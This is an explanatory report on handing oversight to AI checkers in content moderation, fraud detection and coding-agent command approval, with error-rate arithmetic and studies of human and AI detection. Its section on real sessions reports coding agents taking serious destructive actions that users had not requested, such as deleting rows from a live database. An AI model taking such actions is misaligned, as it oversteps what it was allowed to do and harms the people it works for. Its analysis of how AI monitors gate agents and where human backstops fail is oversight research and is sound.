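# Handing Oversight to AI When People Can No Longer Keep Up: Content Moderation, Fraud Detection and Code Review

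## What does it mean to hand checking to an AI, and in what ways do people fall behind?

Delegated oversight means having an AI system make checking decisions that a person used to make, such as whether to allow a video upload, a card payment or a change to a company's software. AI systems now do a large and growing share of this work in content moderation (enforcing a platform's rules on what users post), fraud detection (stopping payments that the cardholder never authorised) and code review (examining changes to a program before they are added).

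### Who does what

Three roles matter in all of these fields. The generator produces the item, and could be a user, a fraudster, a programmer, or an AI model that writes code. The checker decides whether the item passes. The responsible person or team has to answer for the result when a bad item gets through or a good one doesn't. That could be a platform's head of moderation, a bank's fraud team, or the engineer who owns the program.

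In the textbook version, a person checks every item before the handover. Afterward, an AI checks every item, settles most of them and escalates a few, meaning it passes them to a person.

Coding agents, AI models that write software and run commands with little supervision, are a clear example of checking being handed from a person to an AI. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where it can do only limited damage, and has to ask before it does anything outside. It used to ask the user, unless the user had switched approvals off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new option in which a separate AI agent answers the request. If the reviewing agent approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls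 this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the agent's permissions stay the same and only the approver changes. Even so, by OpenAI's count, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than it does under manual approval.

Social networks have also automated much of their checking. In the EU, TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. *Trading nuance for scale?* studied 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms and found that the vast majority were automated. Both figures describe decisions to act against something. Checkers let through far more uploads, and presumably no person looks at most of those either.

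### Four ways of falling behind

The usual reason for handing over the checking is that people can't keep up. That can mean at least four things.

One way people fall behind is that there is too much to check. TikTok removed about 184 million videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, around 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to company figures reported by IT-Online, a South African news site. That implies about 37 billion uploads in the quarter, or 400 million a day. Although any single video might be easy to judge, watching thirty seconds of each would take more than 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

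Code review is heading the same way. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) found that the number of proposed code changes per Meta developer rose 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. The average change merged by a human also more than doubled in size, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period.

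A large number of items can also wear down a person who has time to check each one. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that an AI checker would become the default approver, reports that users approve 97% of the requests. People who read every request might also approve that many, because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. OpenAI's AI reviewer, which doesn't tire, approves about 99% of the requests that reach it.

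With payments, the problem is instead that there is almost no time for each decision. Stripe's fraud system, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a transaction and gives a verdict less than 100 milliseconds after the customer clicks "purchase", according to the company's 2023 account, *How we built it*. Hiring more analysts would not help, because it would not make each review any faster.

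People also fall behind when bad items look just like good ones. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models*, a 2026 article about Mastercard's scoring system, explains that the system can't simply look for anomalies, because fraudsters design their transactions to resemble ordinary shopping. An analyst who sees only one such payment might do little better than guess, even with plenty of time. The signs of fraud, if there are any, lie outside the payment itself. Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026), a sales document for a new type of fraud model, gives the example of a suspicious transaction that connects to subtle behaviour on the account months earlier. A machine that reads the account's whole history could in principle detect that connection.

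Finally, the work can be too complex to follow. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own code, Trębacz (2025) recalled several comments on Trębacz's own code that looked wrong but turned out, after an hour of digging, to be right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the reviewer's comments had a harder job, since they had neither written the code nor had to maintain it. Trębacz's larger worry is that AI agents will produce so much code that people stop understanding the systems they are supposed to control.

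These problems overlap, but they may need different remedies. Visa's payments, for example, are both numerous and fast, at about 329 billion transactions a year, or more than 10,000 a second. More staff will shrink a backlog, and so will a limit on how much the generator may submit. Meta's review system, RADAR, caps the number of changes that any one of its automated code-writing routines can push through in a day. Waiting can sometimes solve a shortage of time. After RADAR approves a machine-written change, the change is held for a set period in which a person can still reject it, though shoppers at a till would not accept such a delay. Where good and bad look alike, extra people and hours help very little, and the checker needs information from elsewhere. Complex work might become manageable if the generator had to submit it in smaller pieces, or if an AI reviewer pointed to one specific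 fault that a person could then confirm.

The reason people fall behind also affects whether they can catch the AI checker's mistakes. If the only problem is volume or speed, a person can take a few hundred of the checker's decisions and mark each one right or wrong without time pressure. Someone who can't tell good from bad, or can't follow the work, can't reliably mark even a small sample.

### Counting the errors

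Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 items a day, of which 5,000 are harmful and 995,000 are harmless. The base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful before any checking, is 0.5%. TikTok also removes about 0.5% of uploads, but a removal rate is only a rough guide to a base rate because it leaves out harmful items the checker missed and includes harmless items it removed by mistake.

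The AI checker catches 90% of the harmful items. This percentage is its recall. It therefore catches 4,500, and the other 500 are misses, harmful items that it lets through. It also flags 1% of the harmless items, which produces 9,950 false alarms. In total it raises 14,450 flags, and 4,500 of them are correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 9,950) ≈ 31%

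When harmless items outnumber harmful ones 199 to 1, a checker that gets 99% of harmless items and 90% of harmful ones right is still wrong in more than two out of three of its flags. There are so many harmless items that a 1% error rate on them produces more than twice as many false flags as correct ones.

Fraud is rarer still, at around 1 in every 1,000 payments according to Stripe, and at that base rate the same checker's precision would drop to about 8%. Stripe's actual system, Radar, does much better than the imaginary one, wrongly blocking only 0.1% of legitimate payments. But in a million payments, that is about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked, roughly the same as the number of fraudulent ones. On these round figures, even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. People in the trade often express precision as a ratio of false alarms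 to frauds caught. Visa compares its new model with an older one at a ratio of 5:1, which corresponds to a precision of about 17%.

Error percentages depend on their denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and presents this as a measure of "enforcement precision". The denominator is all content, not just the content Meta removed, so this is not precision in the sense above. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts total removals in that quarter at less than 1% of content. If the two figures were exactly 0.1% and 1%, one removal in ten would be a mistake. Both are only upper limits, so the true share could be lower or higher.

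Now add people. If someone spends two minutes on each of the 14,450 flags, the reviewing takes about 480 hours a day, or sixty people on eight-hour shifts. Checking all million items by hand at the same pace would take over 4,000 people. That is the bargain on offer: a huge saving in labour, in exchange for 500 harmful items a day that no reviewer ever sees. (Human checkers would miss some too, of course.)

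The calculation assumes that somebody knows which items are harmful. The correct answers used to score a checker's decisions are called the ground truth, and their source varies by field. Visa relies on confirmed chargebacks, which are payments that a bank has reversed after a dispute. TikTok discovers some of its false alarms when it reviews a removed video again and restores it, as it did about 8.8 million times in the first quarter of 2026.

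Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a machine's decision without checking it as carefully as the case requires. A reviewer on the imaginary platform who confirmed every flag would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

### Moving the threshold

Most AI checkers produce a score rather than a yes or a no. Stripe, for instance, gives card transactions a risk score from 0 to 99. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system blocks an item or sends it to a person. Stripe tells its customers to expect that if they lower the threshold, the checker will miss fewer bad items but raise more false alarms.

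The table below shows the imaginary platform at three settings. The middle row is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless items flagged | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 3% | 200 | 29,850 | 14% | 1,155 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 500 | 9,950 | 31% | 482 |
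| High | 75% | 0.2% | 1,250 | 1,990 | 65% | 191 |

At the middle setting, reviewers spend a little over six minutes for each harmful item they find. Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches 300 more harmful items but adds 673 hours of work, so each additional item takes more than two hours.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how bad a miss is. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written companion to the talk, give a formula for the value of a single comment from an AI code reviewer:

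P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making when this is above zero. That condition is equivalent to P(correct) > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*), where *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the effort of verifying the comment and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. If a bug would waste an hour, verifying the comment takes two minutes, and a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of further damage, the reviewer should comment only if the probability of being correct is at least 17%. If the bug would waste ten hours, the threshold falls to 2%.

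OpenAI uses both ends of this scale. For the reviewer that developers see, Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision, reasoning that people switch off a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks used while training a code-writing model, they prefer higher recall at the expense of precision, since false alarms annoy nobody there.

Meta varies the threshold with the source of the code. Its risk model ranks diffs by how likely they are to cause trouble, and a threshold at the 25th percentile lets only the safest quarter qualify for automatic approval. Adams and colleagues describe loosening the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. The default for human-written code is much stricter, at the 5th percentile. Human reviewers handle diffs that are high-risk or fail any of RADAR's other tests.

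An operator can also set two thresholds, so that the system blocks items with the highest scores, passes those with the lowest, and escalates the rest to people. Suppose the imaginary platform automatically removes everything above the high threshold and sends people only the items between the high and middle thresholds. Review work falls from 482 hours a day to about 290. But the platform also removes 1,990 harmless items a day that no one has looked at, and only about one in twelve of the 8,710 items in the reviewers' queue is harmful.

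## How strong is the evidence that people can no longer do the checking?

People may let a bad item through for one of three reasons. Inability means they looked carefully, with all the time they wanted, and still couldn't tell it was bad. Inattention means they could have told but didn't really look. Shortage means there were too few people or there was too little time to check the item properly.

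TikTok's volume of uploads and Stripe's time limit for judging a payment are enough to establish shortage, so it hardly needs an experiment. Inability and inattention are claims about how well people judge, and the remedy depends on which is true. People who can't tell whether something is wrong need training, a better tool or more information, while those who aren't paying attention may only need fewer things to check.

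Most research on inability is about deepfakes, which are images, recordings, videos or text that someone has made or altered with AI to pass as real. The most striking evidence on inattention is a single experiment Anthropic ran on people approving a coding agent's commands.

### Can people spot a deepfake?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people classified 55.5% of items correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

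| Medium | Accuracy | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

The interval is roughly the range of true averages consistent with the data. Every interval in the table contains 50%, so the data can't rule out that people are guessing. They don't show that people are guessing, because the overall interval also contains 60%, and the one for audio runs from below 50% to above 80%. A preprint of the same paper, *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level". The published version, with the same numbers, says only that it was "not significantly above chance", which is all the data support.

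Narrower studies suggest that people do a little better than guess. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which is almost the same as the previous figure but statistically above chance. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people, who correctly judged 65.5% of faces and 54% of voices. The interval for voices runs from 52.6% to 55.3%, so people did slightly better than chance on voices, but still far too poorly to be useful as checkers.

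Average accuracy across real and fake items can also hide how many of the fakes people catch. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people classified images, audio and video in a survey that imitated a social media feed. They were right 51.2% of the time overall, but they recognised 64.6% of the authentic items and only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. In a separate calculation using odds ratios, Diel and colleagues put the chance of detecting a deepfake at 39%, and the interval for that estimate does exclude chance performance. People seem to call things real unless something looks wrong, so they catch fewer fakes than they would by guessing at random.

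### It depends on the fake

Accuracy figures such as 55% or 65% depend heavily on which AI generators a test includes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 lay people the sort of photographs that turn up in small legal disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Half were real and half came from six AI image generators. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but people caught 93% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

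Video shows the same spread. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers caught 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still image, but 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers recognised 68.6% of generated videos from open-source generators and 52.9% from closed commercial ones. (They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as not recognising the fake, so 50% isn't the guessing rate there.)

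The evidence does not clearly show people's accuracy falling steadily towards chance as generators improve. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on everyday scenes, using generators that were then among the newest, including Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Participants got 62.5% right, which is higher than the average for video in the older studies that Diel and colleagues pooled. However, the tests differ so much that the differences could hide a trend.

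### Looking longer, training and second opinions

People's mistakes seem to come from inability rather than inattention. Tan and colleagues sorted the answers by how long people took. The fastest fifth, with a median of 12 seconds, were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. People presumably spend longer on hard images, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless, but people were often wrong even after a long look. They also didn't get worse as they went along, with accuracy of 63.2% on the first five images and 64.2% on the last five.

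*As Good as a Coin Toss* is harder to classify. Its participants scored lower on video and audio than those in most earlier studies, and the researchers suspect that the feed-like setting made them worse. If so, inattention caused some of their errors, and the same people might do better if they were asked to concentrate.

Help can also partly make up for people's inability to spot fakes. Diel and colleagues pooled experiments on ways of helping people and found an average accuracy of 65.1%, with an interval of 55.2% to 74.5%, all of it above chance. But the help included advice from an AI as well as training with feedback and a technique that exaggerates a fake's visible flaws, so the figure doesn't measure what people can learn to do alone.

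Training studies give a better idea of that:

- Five minutes of instruction on common flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, raised the share of fake faces that ordinary people caught from 31% to 51%, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). Super-recognisers, who are unusually good at remembering faces, went from 41% to 64%.
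- Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute session. Accuracy rose 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%.
- Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, told 45 people to attend to overall impressions, such as how symmetrical or memorable a face is, instead of hunting for flaws. Mean accuracy nearly doubled.

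Training that merely makes people more suspicious would help them catch more fakes but also raise more false alarms. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training improved accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points and reduced it on real ones by 5. The analysts in their own study improved mainly on the real images, by 14.2 points, although with so few participants the interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7.

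The result from Dawel and colleagues is the most impressive of these, and a Canadian team replicated it. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* (MacLaurin, 2026) reports that accuracy in the replication rose by nearly 30 per cent in under an hour. Both teams used faces from one family of generators, StyleGAN. The researchers still have to find out whether the skill carries over to other generators, and are working to make it last (Australian National University, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, 2026).

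Asking more people also improves accuracy. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, had 200 people judge face-swapped and genuine videos. Individuals averaged 74% on one collection and 78% on the other. When the researchers combined the ratings from about six people per video, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, accuracy rose to 89% and 93%. So people can usually still tell these fakes from genuine videos if about six of them judge each one, but no large platform is willing to pay for that many reviewers.

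### Would an AI have done better?

Poor human performance is a reason to hand over the checking only if the machine does better on the same items. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison twice in *Is this real?* and got opposite results.

For still faces, 2,203 students rated 200 images each and got 49% right, judging 69% of the fakes to be real. The better of two algorithms got 97% right and the other 79%. For video, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips and got 63% right, while the algorithms got 49% and 39%. The better video algorithm caught 83% of the fakes, but only because it called nearly everything fake, including 86% of the real videos. The researchers deliberately chose video detectors that had not been trained on that collection of clips, but the still-face detectors had a record of finding the traces left by this type of image generator. Both sets of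 fakes are old by now, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that algorithms did better on still faces and people did better on video.

People also did better than AI in the study by Postiglione and colleagues, where 95 AI detectors averaged 61% on one collection of videos and 54% on the other. On the photographs used by Tan and colleagues, four general-purpose AI models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while people caught about half. Those models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the evidence that people can no longer do the checking is strongest for deepfakes, and even there the case for letting AI take over is weak.

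These tests also poorly represent most of what checkers do. Almost all the participants were students or online volunteers with no special training, and they judged items with little or no context. A content moderator mostly has to answer other questions, such as whether a video shows graphic violence or sells drugs, and a person who can't spot a synthetic face may still answer those well. A moderator might also be able to see who posted the video and what else they have posted.

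The experiments also overstate people's ability in one respect, because about half the items in a typical test are fake. Tan and colleagues' participants caught 65.4% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real photographs. If only 1 in 200 photographs were fake, those error rates would give 327 correct flags and about 35,600 false alarms in every 100,000 photographs, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Real reviewers would surely become less suspicious if fakes were that rare, but then they would miss more of them.

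### One dangerous command each

Approving a coding agent's commands is a different kind of task, because a programmer who reads a command can often tell without much difficulty whether to approve it.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's AI checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

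Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 the checker allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person looking over what the AI checker had passed would have caught 6 of its 116 misses here, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This gives little support to the common reassurance that, when oversight is delegated to AI, a person can always review what it has passed.

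People stopped even fewer of the commands the checker missed than their low overall catch rate would suggest. If human refusals had been unrelated to the checker's misses, people should have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands. They stopped 6, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Perhaps the commands the checker missed also looked the most innocent to people. Deepfakes are quite different. In Tan and colleagues' figures, when most of the AI models were wrong about a photograph, most of the people were right more than half the time. The value of a human backstop therefore depends heavily on what people are checking.

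### Were the testers unable or just not looking?

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands presumably didn't get harder to understand, so this looks like inattention, the approval fatigue that Anthropic had already described. But the fall may overstate how quickly any one person tires. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

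Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may not have read the prompts, or they may have read them and missed the danger, or seen it and not cared because the code belonged to somebody else. They were there to finish a coding task, which gave them a reason to click "yes". They also had less reason to look closely than an engineer whose own database is at stake, because they worked in a test environment built for the study and wouldn't have to repair any damage.

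Showing similar testers the same commands and asking whether each one is dangerous would help separate these explanations. If they nearly always said yes, the problem would be attention or motivation, whereas frequent wrong answers would mean inability. Anthropic reports no such test. It also gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, even though a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

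Anthropic sells the product. It also designed the comparison, chose what counted as dangerous and published the result in the announcement that made its checker the default. That is a reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment, ideally with engineers working on their own projects. But the gap is so large that people reviewing their own code would have to catch more than six times as much as the testers did to match the checker's 89%.

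### Individual commands and whole plans

Some evidence comes from real users, who reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. The users and the agent are the same in both cases, and only the question differs. A plan arrives at a natural pause and covers something the user cares about, how the agent will do the job, while a permission prompt interrupts the job for approval of one command and is perhaps the eightieth that day.

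This suggests that people haven't lost the ability or the will to oversee an agent, and that some of the failure comes from what the software has them review. It doesn't show that they would catch dangers in a plan. Users may reject a plan because they want a different design, and plans may be wrong far more often than individual commands are unsafe. To find out, researchers would need to plant the same danger in a plan for some people and in a prompt to approve a command for others.

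Many users have also stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off altogether. These users deliberately chose to stop checking, so "inattention" isn't quite the right word. Their choice does strengthen Anthropic's practical case for an AI checker, because for many users the realistic alternative is no checker.

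### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work, which avoids the problem of testers with nothing at stake. From May to June 2026, the company had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model scored the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the AI checker.

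Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. The AI checker was not yet the default, so the people using it may have differed from those approving by hand in their experience or the kind of work they gave the agent. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and the model that did the grading may have made errors.

The larger problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give how often each kind of session was flagged. If the two kinds were flagged equally often, sessions with the AI checker would have less than half as many serious unrequested harms as manual sessions. But suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of sessions with the checker. Then 10,000 manual sessions would contain about 6 serious unrequested harms and 10,000 sessions with the checker would contain about 7, so the checker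 would have no advantage.

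## What happened when platforms replaced human moderators with AI?

Social networks began automating moderation long before coding agents existed, and twice the shift was sudden enough to compare moderation before and after. In the spring of 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent moderators home because of COVID-19 and relied more on software. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose to start replacing reviewers with large language models (LLMs), AI models that can read and judge text. The effect each time depended on which parts of the work people had been doing.

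### From upload to appeal

Most of the steps in moderation involve no person at all. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the process Facebook used before the latest change, and LLMs now add a step to it:

1. Software compares each post with text, links, images and videos that Facebook has already found to break its rules. It usually removes exact or near-identical copies. Matching catches only what somebody has caught before.
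2. A classifier, which is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, scores the remaining posts. It can recognise some violations that are new. Depending on the result, Facebook leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a person.
3. An LLM can take cases that would otherwise go to a person. The operator can give it the written policy along with the post and ask whether the post breaks the policy. In principle, changing a rule then means editing a document instead of labelling thousands of new examples.
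4. Human reviewers work through a queue of posts that users reported or software picked out. Software also sets the order of the queue, based on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.
5. A user who disagrees with the outcome can appeal, and a person may then look at the post again.

People also supply the automated steps. The matching software works from files that reviewers have confirmed, and the classifier learns from their decisions.

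The share of moderation that software does on its own varies widely by type of violation. The table shows Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
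| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 68% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

Spam makes up nearly half the total, and without it the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. People still made most of the decisions about threats and bullying, which depend heavily on who is talking to whom. So the work that Meta started moving from human reviewers to LLMs was the work earlier software had been worst at.

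### When the moderators went home

At YouTube, software normally flags videos and people check them. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that break no rule, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With few reviewers available during the pandemic, YouTube let the software remove many videos unchecked, knowing that some would be harmless videos that reviewers would normally have cleared. The alternative was to remove only the videos reviewers had time to confirm, which would have left more harmful ones up.

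Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) gives the number of removals before and after YouTube shifted away from human moderators, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
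| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

Uploaders won half of their appeals, up from one in four. This increase is more informative than the doubling of appeals, because removals nearly doubled too and uploaders appealed just under 3% of them in both quarters.

People with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer that half of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos, about 1.4% of removals, are a minimum for the number of mistakes. YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an account) for most videos removed without human review, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal. The true number of mistakes could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand to several million.

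YouTube accepted more wrongful removals in violent extremism and child safety than in other areas, because it thought missing harmful videos there would do the most damage. Removals in those two areas more than tripled. By September 2020, YouTube was bringing more human moderators back.

Some of Facebook's figures rose and others fell. The figures below come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) and two company reports by Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

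| Posts acted on | Jan to Mar 2020 | Apr to Jun 2020 | Jul to Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |

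The fall in self-injury removals on Instagram is the clearest sign of what human reviewers had contributed. Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, said the company relied heavily on reviewers both to judge this material and to improve the software that finds copies of it. Losing the reviewers therefore weakened the automated steps too. Removals recovered the following quarter, when Facebook still had fewer reviewers than usual but gave them the most sensitive material first.

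Hate speech removals rose for a different reason. Facebook had extended its detection software to more languages and improved it in English, and removals stayed high after reviewers began to return. The software clearly removed more content, but the number of removals doesn't show how many were correct.

Appeals would normally give some idea of how many removals were mistakes, but Facebook often couldn't offer them. According to the digital rights group EFF, in the first quarter Instagram users won back about 16,200 posts removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation, and in the second Instagram restored 10. Mistakes are very unlikely to have fallen that much. On Facebook, the company found some mistakes without waiting for appeals. In the second quarter it restored 533,000 posts removed there as terrorist content, or 6% of such removals, up from 3% in the first.

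Facebook also stopped calculating the prevalence of violent content and adult nudity for a time. Prevalence is the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, so it gives some idea of what the checks have missed. Without moderators, Facebook was therefore much less able to measure how their absence affected the platform.

The pandemic is an imperfect test of replacing moderators with AI because it also changed what people posted and how much time they spent online. Some figures were already changing, such as Facebook's removals for self-injury, which had dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million before the first full quarter without the usual reviewers. The software of 2020 was also far less capable than today's LLMs. Still, the episode shows that human review was preventing many wrongful removals at YouTube and finding material on Instagram that the software missed.

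### What the work does to people

Bringing moderators back also exposed them again to material that was making some of them ill. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university, collected reports of moderators having to look at beheadings, child sexual abuse and people being skinned alive. One former Facebook moderator explained that moderators can't scroll past a disturbing video as users can, because they have to watch to the end to find exactly where it breaks a rule. *The Repost* also reported that 140 former moderators at one contractor were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

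Meta agreed to provide counselling for its reviewers under a 2020 settlement in the US. Reviewers can also protect themselves by blurring images or removing the colour, although a recent Australian study questioned how well that works.

The amount of this work is still large. Subtracting automated removals from the totals in Facebook's EU figures leaves those that involved people. Over six months, there were about 87,000 of these for child sexual exploitation, abuse or nudity, and another 47,000 for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Reviewers will also have looked at posts they decided to leave up.

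Sparing reviewers this exposure is a good reason to automate, even if the AI makes as many mistakes as they do. However, it applies mainly to graphic material and has little bearing on whether an AI should judge satire, insults or impersonation. Automation also shifts some of the exposure to the people who label disturbing examples to train the AI. RMIT cites an investigation that found Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an earlier ChatGPT model.

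### Meta's change in 2026

On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Those contractors include companies such as Accenture, and the new tools use LLMs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's early tests had produced several results:

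- The AI caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower.
- It stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of adverts containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

Only the sexual solicitation result compares the AI with people on both misses and false alarms. The 5,000 scam attempts could be a large or small share of the total.

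Meta said that people would still write the policies, train and evaluate the AI systems, and make the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company promised to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and to switch to AI only where the new system had beaten the existing ones in every test.

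By June, LLMs had taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company expected them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The 90% is a share of review requests for some content, although the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presents it as a share of staff. Staff numbers need not fall by the same percentage, because the remaining reviewers may well have the slowest cases.

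People inside Meta told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that the LLMs were blocking or hiding harmless posts, and that the company wasn't measuring their performance well enough. They also believed the main purpose was to save billions of dollars to help pay for AI investment. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that cost was the reason. It said its LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

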